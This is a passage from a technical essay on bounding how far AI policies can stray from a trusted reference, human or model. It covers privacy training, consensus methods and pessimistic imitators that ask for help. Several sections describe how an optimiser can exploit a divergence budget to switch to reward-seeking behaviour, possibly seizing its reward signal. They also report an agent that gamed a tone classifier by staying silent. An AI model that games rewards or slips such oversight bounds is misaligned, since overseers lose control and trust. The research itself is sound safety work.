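| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | not given | 6.0 |

Google's researchers compare VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It nearly matches Gemma 3 on social situations but scores less than a third as high on factual recall. The gap in factual recall would make sense if most trivia appears in few documents, since DP limits what a model can learn from each one. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates the capability lost to privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

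Later tests of free writing show a smaller gap on average. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual claims in the models' texts were supported. The average on AI topics was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2, and on scientific topics it was 39.5%, 50.4% and 39.1%, respectively. The gap was wider in how often the models wrote mostly accurate texts. On the scientific topics, at least half of the claims were supported in 27% of Gemma 3's texts but only 10% of VaultGemma's.

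Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani point out that part of this capability loss comes from protection that a developer doesn't need if users see only the model's outputs and not its weights.

### Where each method pays

Methods that combine models lose good answers in a different way, because an answer needs support from several models. Suppose one of two shard models gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 10⁻⁶, because only the first model's shard contained the relevant article. If the models' overlap is one half, their rescaled minimum returns the answer with a probability of at most two in a million. Adding more models to consensus sampling doesn't help with a question that only one of them can answer, unless the operator also accepts answers with less support.

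The table compares the main costs of each construction. For the capped filter, it assumes that the operator abstains after a rejection.

| | Smaller training sets | Extra models at inference | Rejected samples | Abstention | Lost accuracy | Loss of unusual good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped filter | No | One reference | Nearly all, if texts are long and the models differ | Frequent in the same cases | On tasks the reference rarely solves | At most M times the reference's rate |
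| Best-of-n | No | A scorer | n − 1 of every n | No | Depends on the scorer and the reference | At most n times the reference's rate |
| Anchored Decoding | For the safe model only | One safe model | None | No | Small in tests | Depends on the budget per token |
| CP-Δ with the minimum | Yes, one shard per model | One for each additional shard | Many for whole texts, none token by token | No | None in the first language-model tests | Answers that only one shard supports |
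| Consensus sampling | No | n models in total | Up to R per prompt | Yes, when too few models agree | Depends on the models | Answers that too few models support |
| DP training | No, it needs more data | None | None | No | Large in pretraining so far | Facts found in very few records |

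## Can the same bound be proved when the reference is a human?

Developers may want the trusted reference to be a person instead of another model. For example, a company might want an AI programmer that is never much more likely than its own engineers to do something destructive. Most of the methods so far cannot guarantee this directly. The capped filter, CP-Δ and consensus sampling all compute the probability that a reference gives an output, and differentially private (DP) training uses a retrained model as its reference. A person supplies only samples, so nobody can look up the probability that an engineer would type a certain command. The engineer can't report it herself either, especially for something she would do once in a billion times.

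Best-of-n is an exception because it needs only samples. If ten randomly picked engineers each write a program and a model chooses one, any given program is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it is to be written by a single randomly picked engineer. But people then have to write every program, and ten of them for each one used.

The usual alternative is to train an imitator on records of what people did, and then keep a more capable policy close to the imitator. Let H be the human demonstrator's distribution over actions, I the imitator's and P the policy's. Max-divergences add along a chain, so

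D∞(P‖H) ≤ D∞(P‖I) + D∞(I‖H).

A filter can enforce a limit on the divergence from policy to imitator because both are models, but the divergence from imitator to human can't be computed. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that the KL divergence between a data source and a model trained on it generally can't be estimated, because the source's probabilities are unknown. The exception is a source that is itself a network with readable probabilities. The same obstacle applies to max-divergence.

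Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to produce a model that seldom gives an output far less probability than the source does. Safety requires a bound in the opposite direction, under which the model never gives an output far more probability than the source does.

### Situations that repeat

A bound to the human is easy to prove in one case. Suppose the records contain many independent responses to exactly the same situation, and the imitator replays one chosen at random. Each response is a sample from the human's distribution H, so the replayed response is too. Averaged over the datasets the developers might have collected, the imitator's distribution is exactly H, and the max-divergence is zero.

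If the policy gives each action y at most M times its share of the recorded human actions, then on average over the data it gives y a probability of at most M · H(y), where H(y) is the probability that a human takes that action. This requires no assumption about how people behave.

The average over data matters in the same way as the average over training runs did for DP. Suppose the human causes a catastrophe once in a billion attempts and the developers collect a million records. In 99.9% of datasets the catastrophe is absent, and the imitator never causes it. In the other 0.1% it occurs at least once, and the imitator repeats it with a probability of at least one in a million, a thousand times the human rate. A developer who uses one dataset for years may not know which kind they have. Using each record only once avoids the repetition, because the replayed responses then have the same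 distribution as a series of fresh human responses.

Replay is of little use for most of what people want from AI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model which repeats random examples from an error-free training set makes no errors, but fails at the basic goal of modelling the distribution of text. Such a model gives zero probability to every sentence outside its training set. Agents face the same problem within a few steps. If the environment can respond to each action in ten ways, there are ten billion possible sequences of responses after ten steps, and a million recorded histories leave out nearly all of them.

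### Situations absent from the data

An imitator that always acts has no finite worst-case bound. In a situation that never occurs in the records, it must give some action a positive probability. But a person could behave exactly like the demonstrator in every recorded situation and never take that action in the new one. The records are equally probable under both people, so no analysis of them can show which person produced them, and for the second person the likelihood ratio is infinite. Only an imitator that abstains in such situations has a finite bound, as long as abstaining is itself safe.

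The argument's only assumption about people is that their behaviour fits the records, which is far too cautious for ordinary purposes. A driver who has stopped at 10,000 red lights will almost certainly stop at the next one, even on a street she has never seen. A finite bound therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour carries over from recorded situations to new ones, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that assumption.

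Some assumptions used to prove these bounds are unhelpful for safety. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the KL divergence from imitator to expert, the direction needed for safety. Its imitator mixes the expert's observed action frequencies with a fixed distribution, and uses only the fixed distribution in unvisited states. The bound is finite there only if the expert gives nonzero probability to every action the fixed distribution might pick. If one of those actions is catastrophic, this means assuming that the expert would sometimes take it.

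At the other extreme, a learner might have no idea how to generalise. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, analyse this case for language models. They call an output a hallucination if the source of the training data never produces it, even if it is true. This is also the condition for an infinite likelihood ratio. They assume that the source can produce only K different outputs, and that every output missing from the data is equally likely to be one of them. Suppose K is 1,000 and a billion possible outputs are missing from the data. Their theorem then implies that, with at least 99.99% probability, at least 99% of the probability the model gives to unseen outputs falls on outputs the source never produces.

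Their assumption rules out learning from patterns, so the theorem overstates the danger wherever patterns exist. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced the framework, says that models have no statistical reason to hallucinate about systematic facts. People's behaviour is partly systematic, like the driver's at red lights, and partly arbitrary, like their choice of passwords. But an imitator's developers cannot always tell which kind a new situation will call for.

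Recorded actions can be used to estimate the probability that a human demonstrator will do something new. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the share of recorded actions that occur exactly once. If 5% of the recorded actions occur only once, about 5% of future actions will be new. But the estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so with a million records it is around one in a thousand, which is far too large for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes.

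### What a million demonstrations can show

Even in a situation that repeats, records put only a loose limit on the rate of rare events. If a million independent demonstrations contain no catastrophe, the human's rate could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, because at that rate a million demonstrations would contain no catastrophe about 5% of the time. If the human's rate were that high, a cap of 1,000 times the human's probability would allow a catastrophe in up to 0.3% of attempts.

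A finite sample also creates a conflict between accurate prediction and a max-divergence bound. Chen and colleagues use the example of a source that outputs 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0. A small sample may contain only zeros, and the model that fits it best then gives 1 a probability of zero. This makes the KL divergence from source to model infinite, which is the worst possible result for prediction. But the model is nearly ideal for safety, because it never outputs 1 and is only slightly more likely than the source to output 0.

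A good predictor therefore assigns some probability to events it hasn't seen. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that hasn't occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2), or about one in a million here. If the human's true rate is 10⁻⁹, an imitator that follows this rule is about a thousand times as likely as the human to cause the catastrophe. As with a distilled filter, the excess is too small for any test of predictive accuracy to detect.

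### What behaviour cloning guarantees

Behaviour cloning is the standard way to train an imitator. It treats imitation as prediction and looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove one of the strongest guarantees for it. They assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates the learner considers. With n recorded trajectories and a finite set of N candidates, the learned policy then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

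D²(I, H) ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n.

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√I(y) − √H(y))², and each y is a whole trajectory. The length of the trajectories doesn't appear in the formula. Foster and colleagues show that an imitator's small mistakes need not compound if the same policy applies at every step and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. Earlier analyses suggested that they would, because mistakes would take the imitator into states the demonstrator never visited, where it would make more. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and demonstrator did not grow as episodes became longer.

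The distance also limits the probability of any set of trajectories B:

I(B) ≤ 2 · H(B) + D²(I, H).

Like the relaxed form of differential privacy, this multiplicative bound has an additive allowance, which makes it weak for very rare events. With a million candidate policies, a million demonstrations and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ under the human could be about 37,000 times as likely under the imitator. Reducing the allowance to 10⁻⁹ would take about 37 billion demonstrations.

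A cap on the policy multiplies the allowance too. With M = 1,000,

P(B) ≤ 1,000 · I(B) ≤ 2,000 · H(B) + 3.7%.

This bound is relative to a human, and it may be good enough for common or mild harms, but it guarantees very little about a catastrophe. A million candidates is also a tiny number for a neural network. If every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, ln N rises to about 11 billion, and the formula gives no useful limit until there are more than 20 billion demonstrations. Methods suited to neural networks can count candidates more cleverly, but they still leave an additive error.

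Foster and colleagues instead studied how much reward an imitator loses compared with its expert. An error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ hardly affects average reward, but it matters when an optimiser searches for the trajectories on which the imitator is wrong.

### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove that such a search can succeed even against an ideal imitator. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that no computer can run exactly. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, and halves a program's starting weight for each additional bit of length. It then discards or downgrades programs that fail to predict the demonstrator's actions.

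The theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time, such as the arrival of the first email from a new country. Call this event E. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and write a variant of it. The variant behaves identically until E has happened, and then searches for a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and follows that policy.
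2. The variant needs extra code to describe E, the reward function, the target level of reward and the search. If this takes at most Δ bits, the variant begins with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. As long as E has not happened, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of data can then change their relative weights.
4. When E first happens, the variants therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

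Let G be the reward-seeking policy. After E, every sequence of actions y satisfies I(y) ≥ 2^−Δ · G(y), so the KL divergence from G to the imitator is at most Δ bits. An agent with a KL budget of that size can pursue nearly maximal reward for the rest of its life, even if the demonstrator would never have behaved that way. The agent uses the budget only once, to switch to G. If nothing is urgent, it can copy the imitator, which uses none of the budget, until a suitable event occurs.

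The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents. They use this claim to motivate the theorem, which does not prove it.

More demonstrations help very little. As they cover more simple events, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe, and Δ rises. But simple new events keep occurring, since even reaching a round-numbered time step is one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

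### The teacher who said nothing

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without RL fine-tuning, played the student and was also the imitator the agent had to stay close to. The agent received reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent's KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

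With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but after them Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't sustain it reliably.

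Comparing pairs of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations twice as long without raising the total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A smaller budget per token therefore didn't make the agent's behaviour more normal.

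Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour was also unlikely for the people who wrote Mixtral's training text. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations in the data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human source than from the imitator. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

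### Would a max-divergence cap do better?

A max-divergence cap set at the theorem's budget of Δ bits would still let the agent follow G every time. The inequality I(y) ≥ 2^−Δ · G(y) holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so the max-divergence from G to the imitator is also at most Δ bits.

Below that budget, a KL limit and a max-divergence cap differ greatly. Suppose that after the event the imitator behaves in the reward-seeking way with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent's budget is 10 bits. Under a KL limit, the agent can follow G about 10.5% of the time, because following G a tenth of the time uses roughly 10 bits. Under a max-divergence cap, it can follow G with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. If unhuman behaviour takes a long program to describe, a small cap can keep it extremely rare.

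But the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability, and the true figure could be much higher. Many events and goals can contribute to it, and a practical imitator may generalise badly in ways unrelated to reward. The cap multiplies whatever risk the imitator has.

The silent teacher suggests how such a cap might work in practice. After each token, the agent's budget fell by the log likelihood ratio of the token it had drawn, much as in the running account described earlier. The limit at each step applied to the average, so a single token could still exceed the remaining budget. But silence is close to restricting the reference to one set of outputs, a special case in which KL and max-divergence are equal. A max-divergence cap of 20 nats would therefore probably have allowed much the same conversations.

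A cap of 1,000, or 6.9 nats, would have been stricter. If the imitator gives complete silence a probability of e^-20, a teacher under that cap could stay silent in at most one conversation in 485,000. If the probability is e^-10, the limit is 4.5% of conversations. The limit therefore depends on how much probability the imitator gives to the unwanted behaviour, which developers could measure for silence because they knew to look for it.

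### Objections to the idealised imitator

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network doesn't contain an explicit list of programs that switch goals after an event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their negative result. They argue that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises there may also arise as practical systems become more careful and open-minded. I(y) is positive for strange actions because the imitator gives some probability to actions it can't exclude, and a good predictor should do the same. But this argument doesn't establish how large Δ would be for a real network, and the whole previous calculation depends on Δ.

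A second criticism is that imitators are much safer than the theorem suggests. Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's four authors, make this case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. They also reject the argument that an imitator will act optimally because "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". They argue that a model that behaves like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones is more cumbersome than one that always behaves like a person.

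These claims are compatible with the theorem. The goal-switching programs have little weight, so an imitator acting alone would seldom follow them. The danger comes from adding an optimiser that searches for them. Still, the argument about total control is less reassuring than it looks, because the records contain no example of a person who suddenly had the means to take over. Predicting what a faithful imitator would do with such means therefore also involves a novel situation.

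Cohen and Hutter also answer a worry about idealised induction that they attribute to Paul Christiano. Some programs that fit the data might simulate intelligent beings who broadcast human-like actions so that the predictor relies on them, then later insert harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose which world to imitate. A program that samples directly from the same range of worlds fits the data equally well without simulating the beings, so it should be shorter and receive more weight. This argument is plausible, but they don't calculate the difference in length, and a cap of 10 bits would allow a thousandfold increase in whatever weight the programs with simulated beings keep.

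Cohen and colleagues' own remedy keeps the Bayesian approach but has the imitator ask for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

### Learning from many demonstrators

Most imitators learn from many people, some of whom may behave badly. Suppose 1,000 engineers contribute the same number of programs, and one of them plants a back door in every program she writes. A back door then appears in 0.1% of the demonstrations. Even if the imitator matched the whole group perfectly, a cap of 1,000 would allow the policy to plant a back door every time.

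Sharding and DP can prevent this if the developers treat everything one person contributed as a unit. If each engineer's work all goes into one of two shards, one of the two imitators is never trained on the back door and presumably gives it almost no probability. CP-Δ then keeps the back door rare unless the imitators' output distributions overlap very little. With DP at ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the bad engineer's work can make back doors at most 7.4 times as likely as they would be without it. In this respect both methods are better than a faithful copy of the group, because they suppress what only one member does, but they protect less if several engineers write back doors.

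Neither method bounds the imitator's divergence from the human. Both use another imitator as the reference, trained on somewhat less data, and it may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose no engineer in the records ever faced a simultaneous failure of the main and backup servers. Two imitators of similar design might both respond with a command that wipes the disks, which no engineer would use. The minimum of their probabilities for that command is still positive. If they agree closely on everything else as well, the overlap is near 1 and the reported divergence is near zero, although the divergence from the humans is infinite.

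The theorem gives an exact version of this failure. If event E is absent from all the data, it is absent from every shard, so the argument about goal-switching programs applies to each shard's ideal imitator. Each imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under G, so their minimum does too, and rescaling the minimum can only raise it. The same lower bound holds for the average of the s smallest probabilities in consensus sampling. Adding shards doesn't change the result, because the goal-switching programs get their weight from the prior that all the imitators share, not from the demonstrations.

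## Can an imitator stay within the human's probabilities by asking for help?

Taking the minimum over shards fails after an unprecedented event because each shard's ideal imitator averages over many programs, including the goal-switching ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead takes the minimum over individual programs, each a complete hypothesis about how the human behaves. If one program is correct, the minimum can't exceed the human's own probability for any action. The imitator assigns the remaining probability to asking the human what to do.

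### A minimum over plausible humans

The imitator starts with a list of demonstrator models and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the human chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. Give each action the smallest probability that any kept model gives it.
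4. Add up these probabilities. With the remaining probability, θ, ask the human to choose the action.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because it keeps more models, up to a maximum of 1/α.

Step 3 is the same operation as CP-Δ's min(q₁, q₂), with plausible humans in place of shards. Suppose an engineer looks after a server, and the imitator has kept two models of her. Their predictions mostly match, but only the second predicts that she might wipe the disks.

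| | Restart | Restore a backup | Wipe the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Imitator's own choice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total with asking, if model 1 is right | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Total with asking, if model 2 is right | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The minima add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks 20% of the time. Whichever model is right, no action is more than 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the engineer did everything herself. Rescaling the minima, as CP-Δ does, would allow a factor of 1.25. The difference is much larger when the models disagree more. If the minima added up to only 10⁻⁹, rescaling could make an action a billion times as likely, while asking would at most double its probability.

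The minimum also eases the conflict between accurate prediction and a max-divergence bound. Suppose a million recorded actions in one repeating situation include no catastrophe, and the models differ only in the probability they assign to one. If the models start with equal weights and α is 0.001, the imitator keeps those with probabilities from zero up to at most about seven in a million, because a higher probability would make the record less than a thousandth as likely as it is under a probability of zero. The imitator then gives the catastrophe the lowest of these probabilities, rather than the one in a million that Laplace's rule gives, and asks the human for help at most about seven times in a million actions.

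An ordinary model and its goal-switching variant first predict different actions after an unprecedented event. If the imitator has kept both models, the minimum of their probabilities is close to zero for either action, so it also asks for help. The human's answer then counts against whichever model was wrong.

### The limit on a single step

Let H(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, and I(a) the smallest probability that any kept model gives it. While the true model is in the kept set, I(a) is at most H(a). The imitator also asks with probability θ, and the human then picks a with probability H(a). The total probability of a is therefore

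I(a) + θ · H(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · H(a).

This is a max-divergence bound of log₂(1 + θ) bits relative to the human, even though nobody knows H(a). It never exceeds one bit per step, and at θ = 0.01 it is 0.014 bits.

The true model may drop out of the kept set if the human's early choices happen to be misleading. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They track the reciprocal of the true model's current weight, which starts at 1/w and must reach 1/α before the model can drop out. Because this reciprocal is non-negative and its expected value never rises, it has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the true model stays with probability at least 99%.

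The other 1% plays the same role as δ in differential privacy. If the true model is lost, the guarantee no longer applies, but this doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the remaining models may also assign one a low probability.

If the imitator stopped for good instead of asking for help, the bound would be stronger, because every sequence of actions, however long, would be at most as likely as under the human. But with θ at 0.2, the imitator would get through ten steps only 11% of the time. Asking lets it continue and gives it new data to learn from, but the likelihood ratio can grow with each further step.

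### The limit over a lifetime

For the guarantee to be useful, the imitator must ask less and less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A · (24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. The cube arises because the proof limits the squared disagreement between the kept models on steps where the imitator gets new data. It gets new data only when it asks, which contributes another factor of θ.

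The sum of cubes can be finite even if the imitator keeps asking for help forever, at a falling rate. If θ at step t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6. The imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and by then only about once every thousand steps.

Over t steps, the likelihood ratio of a whole history is at most the product of the factors 1 + θ, which is at most e raised to the sum of the θs. Hölder's inequality limits that sum:

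Σθ ≤ t^(2/3) · (Σθ³)^(1/3).

The lifetime ratio can therefore grow roughly as the exponential of t^(2/3). This is slower than the exponential of t that a fixed limit per step would allow, but still fast. If the cubes add up to 1, the bound passes a billion after about 94 steps, so it no longer restricts a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ under the human.

The sum of the θs is also the expected number of queries, so each expected query adds at most one nat to the bound. The imitator knows θ before it acts, so an operator could keep a running total of log₂(1 + θ), as with long texts, and let the human take every remaining step once the total would exceed K bits. This keeps every history within K bits of the human while the true model is in the set. A limit of 10 bits would allow only about seven expected queries if θ is small on each step. But a step adds nothing to the total if the human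 is certain to take it, so the operator should always ask when θ is large. If θ is at most 0.0001 on the other steps, 10 bits allow about 69,000 of them.

### Preserving unlikeliness

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove a bound on the probability of any bad event B within t steps. The difficulty is that their limit on θ³ is an average over the imitator's possible histories, and the histories in which B happens may involve far more queries than usual. Let p be the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set. Given that this happens, the expected sum of θ³ can be as large as s/p. The result is

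p ≤ H(B) · exp(t^(2/3) · (s/p)^(1/3)).

Because p appears on both sides of the inequality, its upper bound falls only slowly as B becomes less likely under the human. The bound still goes to zero as H(B) does.

With 10 possible actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and a single step, s is 2.52 × 10¹², and the exponent at p = 0.01 is about 63,000. The theorem therefore keeps the event's probability below 1% only if its probability under the human is below about e⁻⁶³⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10^27,400. The limit on queries is just as loose, since it would let the imitator ask for help at each of the first 2.5 trillion steps.

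The single-step bound is far tighter here. Under it, the event's probability at most doubles in one step and grows by a factor of at most 2^t over t steps. For a limit of 1%, the theorem gives the stronger bound only after about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 24 million years at one action per second. The theorem matters in principle because it shows that an imitator that starts out ignorant and cannot restart can keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely, without the bound growing exponentially in the number of steps.

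### The travel agent

A small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggests that the imitator can do much better than these limits. The demonstrator is a travel agent with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she decides whether it should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and good photo opportunities. She requires each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Clients leave if their recommendations become over 100 times more likely under a different set of preferences than under their own.

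The imitator considered all 531,441 possible demonstrators, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients make a request on about three eighths of the steps, so it asked on roughly 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one client, and the imitator used 0.11.

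If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ in this example to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That bound is very loose, since 32,768 steps can't produce a sum above 32,768. But the example is also unusually favourable, because the true demonstrator is on the list and every model is a simple table of 12 probabilities.

### Keeping a stronger policy close to the human

A developer who wants a policy more capable than an imitator can use the pessimistic imitator as its reference. Cohen and colleagues propose this as the remedy for the reward-seeking agents they studied in 2024. They prove that, if the true model is in the kept set, a policy whose KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at most b also has a KL divergence of at most b from the human. This holds because the imitator's probability I(y) is never more than the human's H(y), so replacing I with H in the log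 ratio ln [P(y)/I(y)] cannot increase it.

The same argument works for max-divergence. If a policy P gives every history at most M times the imitator's probability, then

P(y) ≤ M · I(y) ≤ M · H(y).

The policy's divergence from the human is at most its divergence from the imitator plus the imitator's divergence from the human. Nobody could compute the second term, but here it adds nothing, so an enforceable cap relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to the human. Actions that the human would never take remain impossible for the policy.

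I leaves out the probability of asking, θ, so its probabilities may add up to much less than 1. If θ is 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, I's probabilities for whole histories add up to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. A policy that always acts would need a cap of at least 23,000. Under a smaller cap, the policy must sometimes decline to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest having it ask the human in those cases, and giving unfinished histories zero utility to encourage it to act whenever the cap allows.

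### When the human is not on the list

All these theorems assume realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. The list can in theory include every program that runs in linear time, but no program will match a person exactly. They consider it plausible that the imitator will avoid bad events if the closest model does, but they don't prove it.

A small mismatch between the models and the human can break the bound. Suppose an engineer would wipe the disks once in a billion times, but every model gives this a probability of at least one in a million. Neural networks might do this because they never output exactly zero. The minimum across the models is then at least a thousand times the engineer's probability. If the models also agree with one another, nothing triggers a request for help.

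Research on imitation without realizability mostly proves guarantees other than max-divergence bounds. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares a learner's squared Hellinger distance from the target distribution with that of the best available model. If the best model's distance is 10⁻⁴ and the learner's is at most twice that, the bound on an event's probability still includes an additive term of 2 × 10⁻⁴. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) also does not assume realizability, but it compares policies using estimates of long-run reward, which a very rare action barely affects.

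Choosing α is also difficult, because it must be well below w, which the designer doesn't know. If w is 0.1, reducing the risk of losing the true model to one in a million requires α = 10⁻⁷, which raises the limit on θ³ by a factor of 10¹². For a real person, w would be far smaller. Under Solomonoff induction's prior, a 1,000-bit description of the human starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Recording the human before the imitator starts can quickly raise the true model's weight. If half the models confidently mispredict an action, observing that action roughly doubles the true model's weight. But models that each differ from the truth at just one step lose weight only one at a time. Goal-switching programs are a difficult example, because they fit the records perfectly until the event that triggers the switch.

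### Someone has to answer

The human must be available whenever the imitator asks, possibly forever. This is feasible if the task is answering a travel agent's emails, but if the task is driving, the human may have only half a second to respond. The lifetime theorems also assume that the human and the environment respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. Real supervisors may become careless after watching a machine do well, or rush an answer they would have considered carefully while doing the work themselves. The reference is then the human as an interrupted supervisor, who may be less safe than the same human doing the work.

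Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review an earlier experiment by Hoque and colleagues (2021) that tried to make interruptions easier to handle. The imitator started asking for help when its estimated error rose above one threshold and continued until the estimate fell below a second, lower threshold. This grouped the questions into fewer periods but increased their total number.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if an agent's rate of asking for help falls to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even if the human it asks never causes one.

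Their construction divides the situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the others. Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks for help 100 times, it has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, and its chance of getting through all the steps is about four in a million. The pessimistic imitator would be safer because its models would disagree in every new section, but it would have to ask for help thousands of times.

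Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that works if the human's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Instead of Bayesian inference, they rely on an assumption called local generalization, which says that an action the human took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict the human's action, and asks for help if the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the human take the predicted action. It never observes the risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption, much as an event bound holds for every bad set.

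Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this to agents whose actions permanently affect where they end up in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the human's, and the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.

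The bounds also improve slowly. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, that is about 530,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The limit on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so with n = 10, reducing that factor to one in a million would take 10¹³² steps. Because the limit is additive, it doesn't cap how many times likelier the agent is than the human to cause a rare catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing records of the human would improve the bounds considerably.

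Experiments with less formal methods have had partial success. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help when uncertain can help an agent that learned the wrong goal in training. The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarised the answer as "mostly yes", but with "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods. *YRC-Bench*, a benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert, tests agents on a harder version of the problem, in which they can't interact with the expert during training.

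### Can an ensemble stand in for the list?

Nobody can weigh every program that might describe a person, so any practical version needs an approximation. The obvious approximation is to train several neural networks on the same demonstrations, give each action the smallest probability that any of them assigns it, and ask for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

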